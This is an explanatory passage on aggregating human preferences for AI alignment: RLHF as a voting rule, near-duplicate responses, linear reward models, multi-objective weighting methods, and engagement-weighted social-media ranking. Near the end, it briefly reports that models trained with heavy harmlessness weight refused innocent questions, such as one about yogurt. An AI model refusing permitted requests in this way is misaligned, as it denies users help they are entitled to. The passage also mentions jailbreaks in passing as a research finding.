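Disagreement between people is one example of *hidden context*, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't in the reward model's input. People may also make mistakes or use information that the model doesn't receive. Developers sometimes combine comparisons that follow different standards. One Anthropic dataset contains some comparisons about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and the input to a model trained on both doesn't show which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda result covers all these cases, with contexts taking the place of voters.

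Their main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less often. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 unit of benefit when the assistant leaves the grants out, and the other 20 per cent lose 10 units. Users lose 1.2 units on average, but the comparisons show only that 80 per cent of them prefer leaving the grants out.

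If users could report these benefits as numbers, ordinary regression would recover the averages, but comparisons don't contain enough information for this. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can reliably recover people's average reward, even with two people, two responses and unlimited comparisons.

Labellers also have the same reason as voters under Borda's rule to misreport their preferences. In the example with five people, if the three who favour A claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would win with 0.6.

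Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a distribution of possible scores for each response. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. On the Anthropic dataset, this method identified cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Judging responses by the lower end of their distributions also made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The method helps developers notice conflicts and act cautiously, but it doesn't determine whose preferences should prevail.

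### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings. Suppose developers add three close paraphrases of A to the sample, and people split evenly when they compare A with its paraphrases. A's Borda score is now (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.54, and B's is (4 × 0.4 + 1) / 5 = 0.52. A overtakes B, although nobody has changed their mind. Developers can easily merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

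Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes the existing scores, and the two similar responses get nearly the same score. They prove that the standard method fails this test and propose a weighted version that passes.

The weighted method treats responses as points in a space, such as an embedding space. Each sampled response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Developers then multiply the loss from each comparison by the weights of both responses. If A, B and C each start with a third of the space, adding three paraphrases of A splits A's third among the four versions. Together, comparisons with those four versions then count only as much as comparisons with A did before, and B returns to first place.

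The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually across the embedding space, so the method depends on the embedding putting responses with the same meaning close together. If the embedding also puts "take this medicine" next to "do not take this medicine", the method will treat opposite advice as near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on answers to a single prompt, using language models as labellers. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

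### Using majority labels

Before fitting the reward model, many developers ask several people about each pair of responses and record only which response the majority preferred. Every share in the Borda calculation then becomes 1 or 0, and a response's score is the proportion of its pairwise contests that it wins. This is *Copeland's rule*, which the mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. In the example with five people, A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

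Copeland's rule always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one, because no other response can win every contest. So a seemingly routine data-cleaning step replaces one voting rule with another. The drawback is that a 51 per cent majority now counts as much as a unanimous vote. Near-duplicates can also affect the result if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each paraphrase of B gives A another win.

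According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF respects majorities and selects the Condorcet winner if only one person labels each pair. This makes sense, because a single label is also either 1 or 0. But one person's label may not match what most people prefer. If a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs in the example, the labels have a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of making A the winner, a 40 per cent chance of making B the winner, and a 24 per cent chance of forming a cycle.

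*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues also changed the loss to count majorities directly. The changed loss produces Copeland's rule even when several people label each pair. Like the Borda result, this holds only if each response can have any score.

### Scores that depend on shared features

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so developers can't set each response's score separately. In one common design, a language model turns each response into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this design under the name *linear social choice* in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They assume that the features are fixed and that each person ranks responses by a weighted sum of them, with weights that differ from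 person to person. The developer must choose one set of weights for everyone.

A weighted score of features rules out many rankings. If three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, the score can only rank them in that order or in reverse. With two features, it may be impossible to rank the Condorcet winner first. Suppose three responses are at the corners of a triangle and a fourth is at its centre of gravity. Three people each have a different favourite corner and rank the central response second. The central response is the Condorcet winner because it beats every corner by 2 to 1. But its score is the average of the three corners' scores, so it can't be the highest.

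Ge and colleagues proved that fitting such a model can also violate *unanimity*, the requirement that a response score higher than another if everyone prefers it. This is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to scores. The Bradley-Terry method always meets this requirement when each response can have any score. But when the scores depend on shared features, the best-fitting weights can reverse a unanimous preference. This holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses. These methods can also fail to return the majority's ranking, even when the majority preferences are consistent and some set of weights would reproduce them.

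When scores are unrestricted, fitting must make the predicted win rates correct on average for each response. When scores depend on shared features, the errors only have to cancel out for each feature, with each error weighted by the difference between the two responses on that feature. Pairs with large differences therefore have the most influence on the fit, and the model can get a pair of similar responses wrong.

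*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) illustrates this with a single person and a limit on the size of the weights. In the version used here, the person gives the two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1.

| Response | Features | Person's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
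| Z | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The person prefers Z to Y, but the fitted weights, about 0.998 and 0.055, rank Y higher. X is far from the other two responses, and putting nearly all the weight on the first feature best predicts that X wins. Y and Z are so close together that getting their order right would hardly reduce the loss.

Without the limit, larger weights could fit all three comparisons. But when people disagree, the loss itself keeps the weights small, because a big difference in scores adds a large penalty whenever someone prefers the lower-scoring response. In the counterexample by Ge and colleagues, three widely spaced responses each have a near-copy, and two groups disagree about every pair except one response and its copy. The disputed pairs determine the weights, and those weights rank the agreed pair in the opposite order from the one both groups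 prefer.

### Leximax Copeland

Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate unanimity. Sometimes no set of weights can produce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. The direction of a majority doesn't show whether it is unanimous, so in some cases the rule will reverse a unanimous preference.

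Their solution is a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It fills the ranking from the top:

1. List every pair of responses on which everyone agrees.
2. Find the responses that some set of weights can rank first while respecting all the pairs on the list. Put the one with the highest Copeland score in first place.
3. Keeping that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the bottom of the ranking.

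The rule always respects unanimous preferences, and it returns the majority's ranking whenever one exists and some set of weights can produce it. If most people have the same favourite response, the rule ranks it first. Moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. But the rule can't select the central response in the triangle, because no linear rule can.

A computer can check whether a response can fill a given place by solving a set of linear inequalities, and ranking m responses takes roughly m² of these checks. Developers don't need anyone's complete ranking, only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, which they could estimate from a sample. The rule depends more heavily on the assumption that every person's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. Without that assumption, there may be no set of weights that respects all the unanimous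 preferences, and then the rule can't fill first place.

### More flexible models and more balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy showed that using a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity. Violations can still occur if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or if it comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. In both cases, two features and three voters are enough to produce a violation.

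These results show that every such model fails on some set of comparisons, but not that such sets are common. The counterexamples also grow with the model. For a polynomial of degree 10, the construction uses 112 carefully placed responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that many labellers are unlikely to agree completely. They think unanimity matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that scores it lower is clearly wrong.

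Changing the data can prevent this mistake for linear rewards. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. If all directions are equally common and all lengths are equal, fitting the weights in the usual way respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that are not in the data. The theorem requires at least two voters whose weights point in different directions. The proof works because, with such balanced data, turning the fitted weights towards a voter's own weights always reduces that voter's loss. If the fitted weights violated a unanimous preference, they could be turned towards every voter at once, so they couldn't have been the best fit.

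Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference. Balancing the directions is harder and may require new comparisons, especially with hundreds of features. Even with perfectly balanced data, the model may not follow consistent majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51 per cent of votes favour one direction and 49 per cent another, following the majority means ignoring the minority, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the outcome. A compromise between the two directions may be better.

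### Measuring exceptions to a linear score

Nasipuri and colleagues (October 2026) leave the features and comparisons unchanged and allow exceptions by adding a separate correction, or *slack*, to each response's linear score. They then compute the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, with each preferred response ahead by at least a chosen margin. If majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous preference. The corrected scores always rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one. This requires no assumptions about how people form their preferences.

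Suppose responses A, B and C have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, and everyone ranks them B, C, A from best to worst. No linear score can produce this ranking without a correction, called slack. If each response must outscore the next by a margin of at least 0.001, a weight of 0.0005 on the feature and slack of 0.0015 for B give scores of 0 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.001 for C. A margin ten times smaller would make the slack ten times smaller too, so the total slack is hard to interpret without knowing the margin. Some slack may be necessary even when a linear score could produce the right ranking, if it couldn't do so by the chosen margin.

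The corrections also apply only to responses that people have already compared, so for new responses developers have to rely on the linear part alone, which may still contain errors. Nasipuri and colleagues propose a second version that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, though this increases the slack.

They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. For each of 500 questions, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows how often the linear part of each score reversed the group's preference.

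| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Least slack, with a penalty for errors | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |

The total slack in the first version was about 0.002. Corrections alone would have needed up to 0.02, so the features removed most of the need for corrections. The comparison with Bradley-Terry is limited because the new methods are designed to match the majority preferences that the table counts, while Bradley-Terry is designed to predict individual choices. The researchers also measured the errors on the same comparisons they used to fit the scores, so the table doesn't show which method would rank new statements best.

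### The cost of more detailed features

Adding features lets a linear score produce more rankings, but it also reveals more conflicts. Dong and colleagues proved that the total error is exactly the sum of *embedding loss*, which comes from merging different responses, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

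In one example of a three-response cycle, a model with one feature can't distinguish two of the responses, and its best prediction is even odds for every pair. The resulting loss is 0.08 bits per comparison, all of it embedding loss. With a second feature, the best prediction and the total loss stay the same, but the loss is now all agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues proved that the error can't fall below a certain level, which depends on how common and how strong the cycles are. In their argument about adding dimensions, they assume that a more detailed embedding never merges responses that a simpler one kept apart. They also show only that adding dimensions raises a lower limit on the loss of agreement, so the loss itself may sometimes fall. In Chatbot Arena, a single score for each model fits the votes almost as well as anything could, so little agreement is lost.

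Developers can't rely on training to find the best level of detail. Dong and colleagues found that when developers repeatedly update the embedding, the reward and the mix of responses together, neither source of error necessarily shrinks from one round to the next. The process can converge only when every response the model still produces has the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them.

### Average effects on each person

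A ranking of responses doesn't show how a model affects each person over many decisions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026) summarised these effects in an *impact vector* in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. For each choice between two responses, they subtract the second response's features from the first's and multiply the difference by the probability that the model chooses the first, minus one half. The impact vector is the average of these products over all choices. If people value responses by a weighted sum of features, this vector determines how much each person gains or loses compared with choosing at random.

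Standard RLHF provably has the same average effect on every person as a lottery in which the model answers each query by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice. The proof uses the same balancing condition as the proof that unanimity can fail. The fitted model can mispredict choices between individual pairs of answers, but the errors cancel out for each feature, and here only the features affect people's welfare. If labellers make no mistakes and each has the same chance of labelling every query, the result is a *random dictatorship*, in which everyone has a chance of deciding, so nobody has a reason to misreport their preferences.

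This result is compatible with the finding that labellers can gain by misreporting, because the two concern different uses of the scores. In the earlier example, developers look for the response with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between two responses according to the fitted probabilities, so a response with a small lead wins only slightly more than half the time. They also assume that queries after deployment follow the same distribution as queries in training. The equivalence no longer holds if developers push the model harder towards high scores.

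A random dictatorship can still be bad for some people, because a large group with weak preferences will usually prevail over a small group with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several methods using the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot responses. RLHF, a random dictatorship, and even the model that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone and maximising total welfare subject to that minimum. In these data, a higher minimum reduced average welfare, mainly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with those of most others.

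## What is lost when several goals are added up with weights?

Ordinary RLHF folds every quality of a response into one score, so nobody can later ask the model for a little more caution or a little more detail. In *multi-objective alignment*, developers fit a separate reward model for each goal, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. They usually combine the scores with a weighted sum:

R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)

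Here rₖ(y) is response y's score on goal k, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Turning several scores into one number is called *scalarisation*. It needs scores whose differences are meaningful, not just rankings.

The goals being added up often conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) scored the same chatbot responses with one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. The two models agreed on which response in a pair was better only 26 per cent of the time, whereas unrelated scores would agree half the time. For summaries, scores for quality and for faithfulness to the original text agreed 44 per cent of the time, so those goals barely conflict.

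A response is Pareto-optimal if no other response is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of score combinations that Pareto-optimal responses achieve. Researchers apply the same idea to whole models, using each model's average scores. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes the aim as a Pareto front of language models, with one model for each set of weights, because groups with different priorities need different models.

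### A balanced response that no weights select

Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses to a risky question. A full answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 10, and a partial answer with warnings scores 4 on both. All three are Pareto-optimal.

| Weight on helpfulness | Full answer (10, 0) | Refusal (0, 10) | Partial answer (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
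| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The partial answer never ranks first under any weights, because one of the two weights is always at least one half, so one of the extreme responses always scores at least 5.

A model that tosses a coin between the extremes averages 5 on both goals, which beats the partial answer on both. Nothing is lost on average, then, by using a weighted sum. But the coin toss never produces a balanced response, since half the users get a harmful answer and the other half get a refusal. Lee and colleagues point out that positive weights can reach the whole front if developers can mix models freely, though the paper calls this an idealisation for any single model. Otherwise weights reach only the *supported* part, which consists of the points that rank first under some weighting.

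This matters if people judge a response by its weaker score, because they then prefer the partial answer. People who judge by a weighted sum lose nothing, since they always prefer one of the extremes.

RLHF also penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, so the partial answer keeps some probability. If the three responses start out equally likely, the weights are equal and training multiplies each probability by e^R, the model gives the partial answer 16 per cent of the time and each extreme 42 per cent. If the penalty is a fifth as strong, so that the multiplier is e^(5R), the partial answer falls to 0.3 per cent.

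A different formula, *Chebyshev scalarisation*, can select the partial answer. It multiplies each score's shortfall from the best achievable score by the goal's weight, then picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the partial answer wins because its largest shortfall is 3, while each extreme's is 5. It wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625.

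*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the linear sum with the Chebyshev formula on a simulated task with many balanced outcomes of this kind. The linear sum found only the extreme solutions, and the Chebyshev formula found several more. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated outcomes instead of one score, found most of them and settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two took 150,000. The difference disappears when goals don't conflict. In one test in *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the Chebyshev formula to improve the software around AI agents, a single design was best on both goals.

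Weights are an awkward control even when they can select a balanced response. If the partial answer scored 6 on both goals, it would win at any helpfulness weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the weight from 0.42 to 0.58 would change nothing, but raising it slightly further, to 0.62, would replace the partial answer with the full one. Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced trade-offs. *SURF* (2026) corrects for this by choosing the weights so that repeated training runs spread evenly along the front.

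### One model for any weights

The simplest way to offer different trade-offs is to train a separate model for each set of weights, but this takes a lot of compute. Rewarded Soups uses less by training one model per goal and averaging their parameters in proportion to the weights. Bone Soups refines this by training each model on a mixture of goals before averaging. Other methods train a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea feeds the weights into the model's layers.

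The system that Lee and colleagues built, MAESTRO, puts the weights in the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training alternates between two steps:

1. Draw some weights at random, see how well the current model scores under them, and shift the random draw towards the weights with the lowest scores.
2. Draw new weights from the shifted distribution and train the model to score well under them.

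The first step acts as an adversary. Without it, training maximises the average over a fixed distribution of weights, and a model can do well on average while doing poorly in a small region of weights where good responses are hard to find. Developers can't simply choose a better distribution in advance. Of the three that Lee and colleagues tried, the one concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

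The table compares the methods on LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, at eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. Its last column gives each method's weighted score at the weighting where it did worst.

| Method | GPU hours | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each weighting | 101.9 | Not given |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 0.41 |
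| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO's advantage shrank when the goals barely conflicted. On summaries, it came third on average score, and Bone Soups had the best worst score.

Equal weights can produce a compromise. When a user asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness and refused when it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. So real responses don't always follow the pattern of the three in the example. But MAESTRO still trains on a linear sum, and its theoretical guarantee covers only the supported part of the front. The adversary also protects neglected weightings rather than neglected people, so training may go towards trade-offs that nobody wants.

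### Minimum levels instead of weights

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, asks what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means in practice, and proposes MOPO, which maximises one primary goal while keeping the others above minimum levels. A rule that picks the most helpful response with a harmlessness score of at least 3 would choose the partial answer, which no linear weights can select. In a toy problem with a known Pareto front, Agnihotri found that a rule of this kind came close to the front, while training on weighted sums missed much of it.

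For language models, however, MOPO applies the minimum to an average over responses. A model that gives the full answer 70 per cent of the time and refuses the rest of the time averages 7 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. It meets the minimum and is more helpful than the partial answer, so MOPO, like a weighted sum, does not select the partial answer.

The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. In its basic form, MOPO's solution multiplies each response's original probability by an amount that grows with

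p(y) + λq(y)

where p(y) and q(y) are how often people prefer y to other responses on the primary and secondary goals. The number λ rises when the model falls short of the minimum and falls when it has room to spare. This is still a weighted sum, except that the developer sets a minimum and the algorithm finds the weight.

Developers rarely know which minimums are achievable, so MOPO regularly resets them to a chosen fraction of the level the model has already reached. This makes training practical, but the minimums then reflect the model's progress rather than anyone's view of how much harmlessness is enough.

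Agnihotri tested MOPO on models from phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows normalised scores for Zephyr-7B with three goals. PARM uses a weight-conditioned reward model to guide the language model's output.

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

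The two multi-goal methods, MOPO and PARM, both avoid the heavy losses that come from training for helpfulness alone. MOPO does better than PARM on helpfulness and humour but worse on harmlessness, so neither dominates the other. Someone still has to decide whether the gains are worth the loss.

### Letting the algorithm choose the weights

Another approach doesn't require the developer to choose weights or minimums. For each goal, the *gradient* is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters would improve that goal fastest. The algorithm takes a small step whenever one would improve every goal, and stops at a *Pareto-stationary* point, where the gradients, multiplied by some set of weights, add up to zero. Every Pareto-optimal model meets this condition under standard assumptions, but a stationary model may still be far from the best available, because larger changes could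 improve every goal.

Earlier methods had to compare the gradients directly. With ten goals and ten billion parameters, this takes about a trillion operations each time the algorithm chooses weights. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduced PAMA, which needs about ten operations. PAMA uses a response's *advantage* on each goal, which is how far its score exceeds the expected score, and counts negative advantages as zero. It then picks the weights that make the weighted sum of advantages as small as possible. For a response with advantages of 3 for humour and 1 for length, all the weight goes to length and the sum is 1.

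If we apply this rule to each response separately, training reinforces only responses that do better than expected on every goal. This favours balanced responses, but training can stall. A model that gives the three responses in the earlier example equally often averages 4.67 on each goal. None of the three beats that average on both goals, so the model does not change, even though giving only the two extreme responses, equally often, would average 5 on each goal.

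He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with fixed weights and an earlier gradient method on models with 125 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fixed weights made responses longer but hardly any funnier, while PAMA improved both. In all three main experiments, one of the two goals was length, which is easy to increase and which many users don't want, so the results are weaker evidence about harder conflicts such as helpfulness against harmlessness. PAMA also produces only one model per run, without letting anyone choose its position on the Pareto front.

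### Whose weights?

Halpern and colleagues argue that a training objective alone cannot settle how to treat real disagreement between people. A model that accepts any weights leaves that question to whoever enters them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Orchestrator* that users may not know what weights to enter, for example when they want advice on a sensitive political topic. The researchers train a small network to choose weights for each prompt. It learns from responses that labellers preferred, giving the most weight to the goals on which those responses scored highest.

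The labellers therefore determine the weights without knowing it. A high score is also poor evidence that a goal mattered to them, since almost any answer to a question about recipes would score high on harmlessness. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that weights taken directly from reward scores worked worse than random ones. Its system adjusts the weights and the language model together, which improved results for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. But it selects weights partly because they make the model's own high-scoring responses easier to predict, which is not a reason for users to accept those weights.

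When many people share one model, an obvious solution is to average their weights. This can give a different result from a majority vote on the responses:

| Person | Weight on helpfulness | Score for full answer | Score for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |

Two of the three people prefer the full answer, but averaging all three people's weights favors the refusal. Averaging the weights is the same as averaging everyone's scores, so person 3's 10-point lead for the refusal outweighs the other two people's 2-point leads for the full answer. This is a good reason to choose the refusal if person 3 cares that much more. But we can't tell from the weights whether they do, because each person's weights add up to one and so record only how that person values one goal relative to another.

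Averaging also rewards people who exaggerate their weights. If persons 1 and 2 each claim a weight of 0.9, the average becomes 0.6 and the full answer wins. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) proves that when a majority and a minority each report weights, the majority can always report weights that make the average match its true preferences.

With two goals and an odd number of people, using the median weight avoids both problems. As the weight on helpfulness rises, a person's preference between two given responses changes at most once. So the person with the median weight always agrees with the majority, much as in Black's theorem. Here the median is 0.6, so the full answer is chosen.

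This solution doesn't extend to three goals. If three people each care about a different goal, the responses can form the same pattern as the earlier triangle. A balanced response is then everyone's second choice and the Condorcet winner, but no set of weights ranks it first.

Minorities still win more disputes under averaging than under a majority vote on every decision, where a united majority would win every dispute. But *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* shows that a minority gets less than its proportional share. We can draw each group's weights as an arrow, with negative weights for features the group dislikes. Suppose the arrows have equal length, disputes in every direction are equally common, and the minority is a quarter of the population. If the arrows are at right angles, the minority wins about 20 per cent of disputes. If they are 150 degrees apart, it wins only 9 per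 cent.

Pooling everyone's data into one model may have a similar effect. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested this on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The pooled model made the same choice as a simple vote for favourites in 84 per cent of rounds. The model and the vote each agreed less often with five rules designed to give each group influence in proportion to its size. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) let users vote on the goals themselves in a traffic simulation, where proportional voting worked better than majority voting.

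### Why developers still use weights

Weights make a trade-off explicit. A developer who publishes a setting of 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness gives critics a specific choice to dispute. MOPO and PAMA also use weights, but their algorithms choose them during training, where users can't see them. *BalancedDPO* (2025) avoids weights by taking a majority vote among the reward models. This removes the need for a common scale, but it ignores how large the differences in reward are.

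Weights are also easy to adjust and take little computation to use. With MAESTRO, a user can change the trade-off by editing one line of the prompt, without retraining. Although a weighted sum can overlook good compromises, the response with the highest sum is always Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive, because any response that was better on one goal and no worse on the others would have a higher sum.

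The scores that the weights multiply are less transparent than the weights themselves. On one dataset, Lee and colleagues found that models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them lower scores.

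## How do recommender systems combine many users and many signals?

Social media feeds also rank posts by weighted sums, but most of the terms are predictions of what a user will do, such as liking a post or replying to it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a sum is typically the core of a platform's ranking algorithm, often with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. The paper draws on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Each user gets a personal ranking, but other users affect it because the predictions come from models trained on everybody's behaviour.

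### From predictions to one score

To score a post for a user, the platform multiplies the predicted probability of each action by that action's weight and adds the results. For viewing time, the prediction is a number of seconds instead. Platforms draw on four kinds of signal:

| Signal | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, replies, viewing time | What the user does |
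| Survey about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" | What the user says on reflection |
| User control | Blocking an account, asking for fewer such posts | What the user asks for |
| Quality measure | A score for spam or informativeness | A judgement that doesn't depend on the viewer |

Few users see a survey, so platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add the prediction to the sum. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys in this way. One of them reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the survey term weakly predicts what a given person thinks of a given post.

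Twitter published its weights in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had done so before. The company, now called X, published new weights in August 2026. The table combines the 2023 weights listed by PostEverywhere, a software vendor, with the 2026 weights reported by Social Media Today and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code.

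| Predicted action | 2023 | 2026 | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 | The post seems worth showing to someone elsewhere |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | – | Interest in a conversation |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | A wish to answer, whether friendly or hostile |
| Staying in the conversation for two minutes | 10 | – | Attention |
| Following the author | – | 4 | A wish for more from this author |
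| Repost | 1 | 1 | A wish for others to see the post |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | Mild approval |
| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 | Attention |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43 | A request for fewer such posts |
| Muting the author | as above | −59 | A request for nothing from this author |
| Report | −369 | −234 | A belief that the post breaks the rules |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not counts of what other people have done. Many people misread them in 2026, repeating that one report cancels 468 likes because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. In fact, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in a viewer's predicted chance of reporting a post cancels a rise of 46.8 points in that viewer's predicted chance of liking it. According to comments in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect. A weight therefore reflects both how much an action matters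 and how rarely it happens, so we can't read X's priorities directly from the table.

Changing the weights can still reverse a ranking. Suppose a user's predicted reactions to two posts are as follows, and we ignore all other signals:

| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | 2023 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 20% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Provocative | 4% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.28 | 0.08 |

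The provocative post ranks first under the 2023 weights and second under the 2026 ones, although the user and the predictions are the same.

X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. An author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, but the second keeps only 62.5 per cent and the third 43.75 per cent. Suppose Ann's two posts score 0.30 and 0.20, and Bob's only post scores 0.15. Ann's second post falls to 0.125, behind Bob's. If Ann deletes her first post, the second keeps its 0.20 and overtakes Bob's. This breaks Arrow's independence condition, since the order of two posts depends on a third. The violation is deliberate and sensible, because a reader who has just seen one post by Ann may get less out of another.

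Platforms want to know which weights keep users coming back over the long term, but Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way of working this out. Short experiments can be misleading. For example, Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, a change that mainly affected clickbait and pages full of advertising. These users were viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts than others after a month, but were less active after two years.

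### What people do and what they say they want

Economists call the preferences people show through their behaviour *revealed preferences*, and the ones they report *stated preferences*. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

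The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the newest-first one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this one | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this one, political tweets only | −0.18 |

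Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, so it reflected their stated preferences to some extent. But it showed political tweets that they wanted less than those a newest-first list would have shown. That list already reflects users' deliberate choices about whom to follow, so the extra anger in the engagement ranking didn't come simply from those choices.

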